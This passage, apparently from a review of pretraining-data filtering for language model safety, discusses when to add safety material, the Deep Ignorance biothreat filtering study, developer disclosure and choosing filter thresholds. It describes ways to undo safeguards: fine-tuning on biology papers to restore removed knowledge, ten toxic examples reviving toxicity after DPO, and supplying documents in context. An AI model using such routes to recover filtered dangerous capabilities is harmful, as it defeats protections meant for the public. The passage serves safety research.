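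The result doesn't show that removing harmful text makes a model less safe, because every model in the comparison avoided raw harmful pages for at least part of training and none trained on the unfiltered web. A fairer test of the researchers' explanation would add refusals to the safe-only corpus without adding any other harmful material. If that model became as safe as the others, seeing refusals would matter more than understanding harm.

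All four models then went through the same instruction tuning, which included safety examples, and were fine-tuned on school mathematics. After this fine-tuning, the model that received the safety material at the 20% mark was the safest with ordinary sampling. With Safe Beam Search, the model that had the material from the start was the safest, presumably because it had more time to learn what the warning token meant.

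The effects of timing and quantity are hard to separate because the models that started on the safety material earlier also saw more of it. Sam and colleagues point out that more material didn't always produce a safer model, so quantity can't explain everything. The error bars in their safety results come from sampling answers five times, not from repeating the pretraining, so the best starting point could change if the models were pretrained again.

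Introducing the material early did not reduce the models' ability. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 37.2% with the material from the start of pretraining, 36.7% from the 20% mark, 35.6% from the 60% mark and 36.1% with safe text only. Nearly all the difference between 37.2% and 36.1% comes from a trivia test, on which the scores were 12.7% and 6.0%. The models given the material early also complied slightly more often with harmless requests. A developer who has already paid for the rewritten text therefore has little reason to wait until late in pretraining to use it.

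### Attitudes and technical knowledge

Filtering has worked much better against narrow technical knowledge than against bad attitudes. In the best-known example, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text that could help someone create a biological threat. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without this text, and tested them on harmless questions used as a proxy for the dangerous knowledge.

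Their filter had two stages. A list of technical terms flagged documents that might be relevant, and a classifier then checked only those, so filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the pretraining corpus. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the target subjects, and the researchers saw no loss of ability elsewhere.

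They then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on biology papers. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as models with the best post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of those safeguards.

By contrast, filtering out harmful text in general has sometimes left models more willing to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for technical procedures because these depend on precise facts that appear in only a few documents, so a model trained without those documents lacks the facts. Toxicity and compliance don't require such precise knowledge. A model can learn contempt from novels, court reports and arguments about football, and it can combine polite words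 into an insult it has never seen.

Filtering also protects less when the removed text is easy to replace. An attacker who wants to restore missing technical knowledge has to find or write accurate documents. The biology dataset and its companion tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to obtain. But anyone can write ten insults in a few minutes, and ten toxic examples were enough to bring back some toxicity in models treated with DPO or REPO.

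This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. The biology and toxicity studies used different models, filters and attacks. Researchers could test it by filtering each kind of text out of the same corpus and measuring how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the missing behaviour. The distinction between facts and attitudes also isn't perfectly sharp, since the experiment with invented drugs showed that a model can work out some removed facts from harmless ones.

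Filtered models could still answer a question when O'Brien's team supplied a relevant biology abstract with it. A model that searches the web can therefore find the knowledge that was filtered out of its training data. Adding a post-training safeguard helped, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

### What developers disclose

It is hard to find out how much hostile text companies remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports, mostly on models released up to 2024. They found no mention of filtering for harm in the reports on ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. For Gemma, Google reported using rules and classifiers to remove "harmful or low-quality content" but gave few details. Meta's Llama 3 team detected toxic text but did not remove it, and used the results in later safety work.

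More developers discussed filtering in 2025. O'Brien and colleagues cite documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google that mention removing harmful pretraining text. None gives precise details of what the company removed, how much, by what method, or how it checked the results. The public therefore can't tell whether "harmful" means instructions for weapons, racist abuse or both.

A more recent example is the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). Beam's developers removed sexual content and unnecessary personal data from the pretraining corpus, and they plan to add detection for individual kinds of harm. They relied on post-training for much of the model's behaviour, training one copy to be capable and another to be safe, then using both as teachers for the final model. The report doesn't list insults or hate speech among the material removed.

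Maini and colleagues propose that developers publish a "data safety report card" with each corpus, showing how its documents score for harm and how often phrases from various harmful categories appear per million tokens. The card would show how much hostile text a corpus contains, but it would be more useful if it also listed removal rates for different dialects and groups, since a corpus could get an excellent safety score by leaving out groups that are often abused.

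### Choosing a filter for three products

The best filter depends on what the developer is building. Suppose a developer counts a 5% fall in toxic generation as worth a 1% loss in either toxicity identification or question answering. These weights are only an illustration. With Longpre's results for C4, the value of a filter is then

value = 0.2 × fall in toxic generation + change in identification + change in question answering.

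For a base model that the developer releases openly, the thresholds of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 have values of about 0.2, 2.0, 3.2 and 2.5. So 0.5 is the best choice, because a lower threshold sacrifices too much identification. But the formula doesn't account for whose text is removed, and a threshold of 0.5 removes a quarter of the corpus. The developer should first look for harmless pages among the deletions and restore them, then consider rewriting or tagging the remaining hostile pages instead of deleting them. Filtering out narrow, dangerous technical knowledge makes the most sense for an openly released model, because anyone can fine-tune it and the developer can't take it back.

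A hosted assistant goes through post-training before anyone uses it, so the benefit of filtering depends on how much of the fall in toxic generation remains afterwards. If a fraction f remains and the downsides of filtering stay the same, the value of filtering at the 0.5 threshold is 7.0f − 3.8, which makes it better than not filtering only if f is above 0.54. In the 4chan experiment, SFT alone removed the whole gap between the clean model and the one trained on data with 10% 4chan text.

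The developer of an assistant should therefore put more effort into DPO and testing the finished model than into a strict toxicity filter. Tags and examples of refusals are a better use of the pretraining budget, especially if customers can fine-tune the model. The developer should still keep hostile text out of the last stage of pretraining, since late documents about misbehaving AIs had the most lasting effect in Tice's experiment. In that experiment, adding documents about well-behaved AIs also worked better than filtering out text about AI.

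A moderation classifier only outputs a label, so its developer can ignore toxic generation and mostly ignore question answering. Toxicity identification matters most, and it improved by 1.4% with the inverse filter and fell by 5.2% with the strictest toxicity filter. The developer should therefore keep the hostile text and perhaps remove some of the blandest pages. Keeping harmless text in minority dialects and harmless discussions of sexuality is equally important. If these dialects and subjects appear only in abusive training posts, the classifier is likely to flag harmless posts by the people it should protect.
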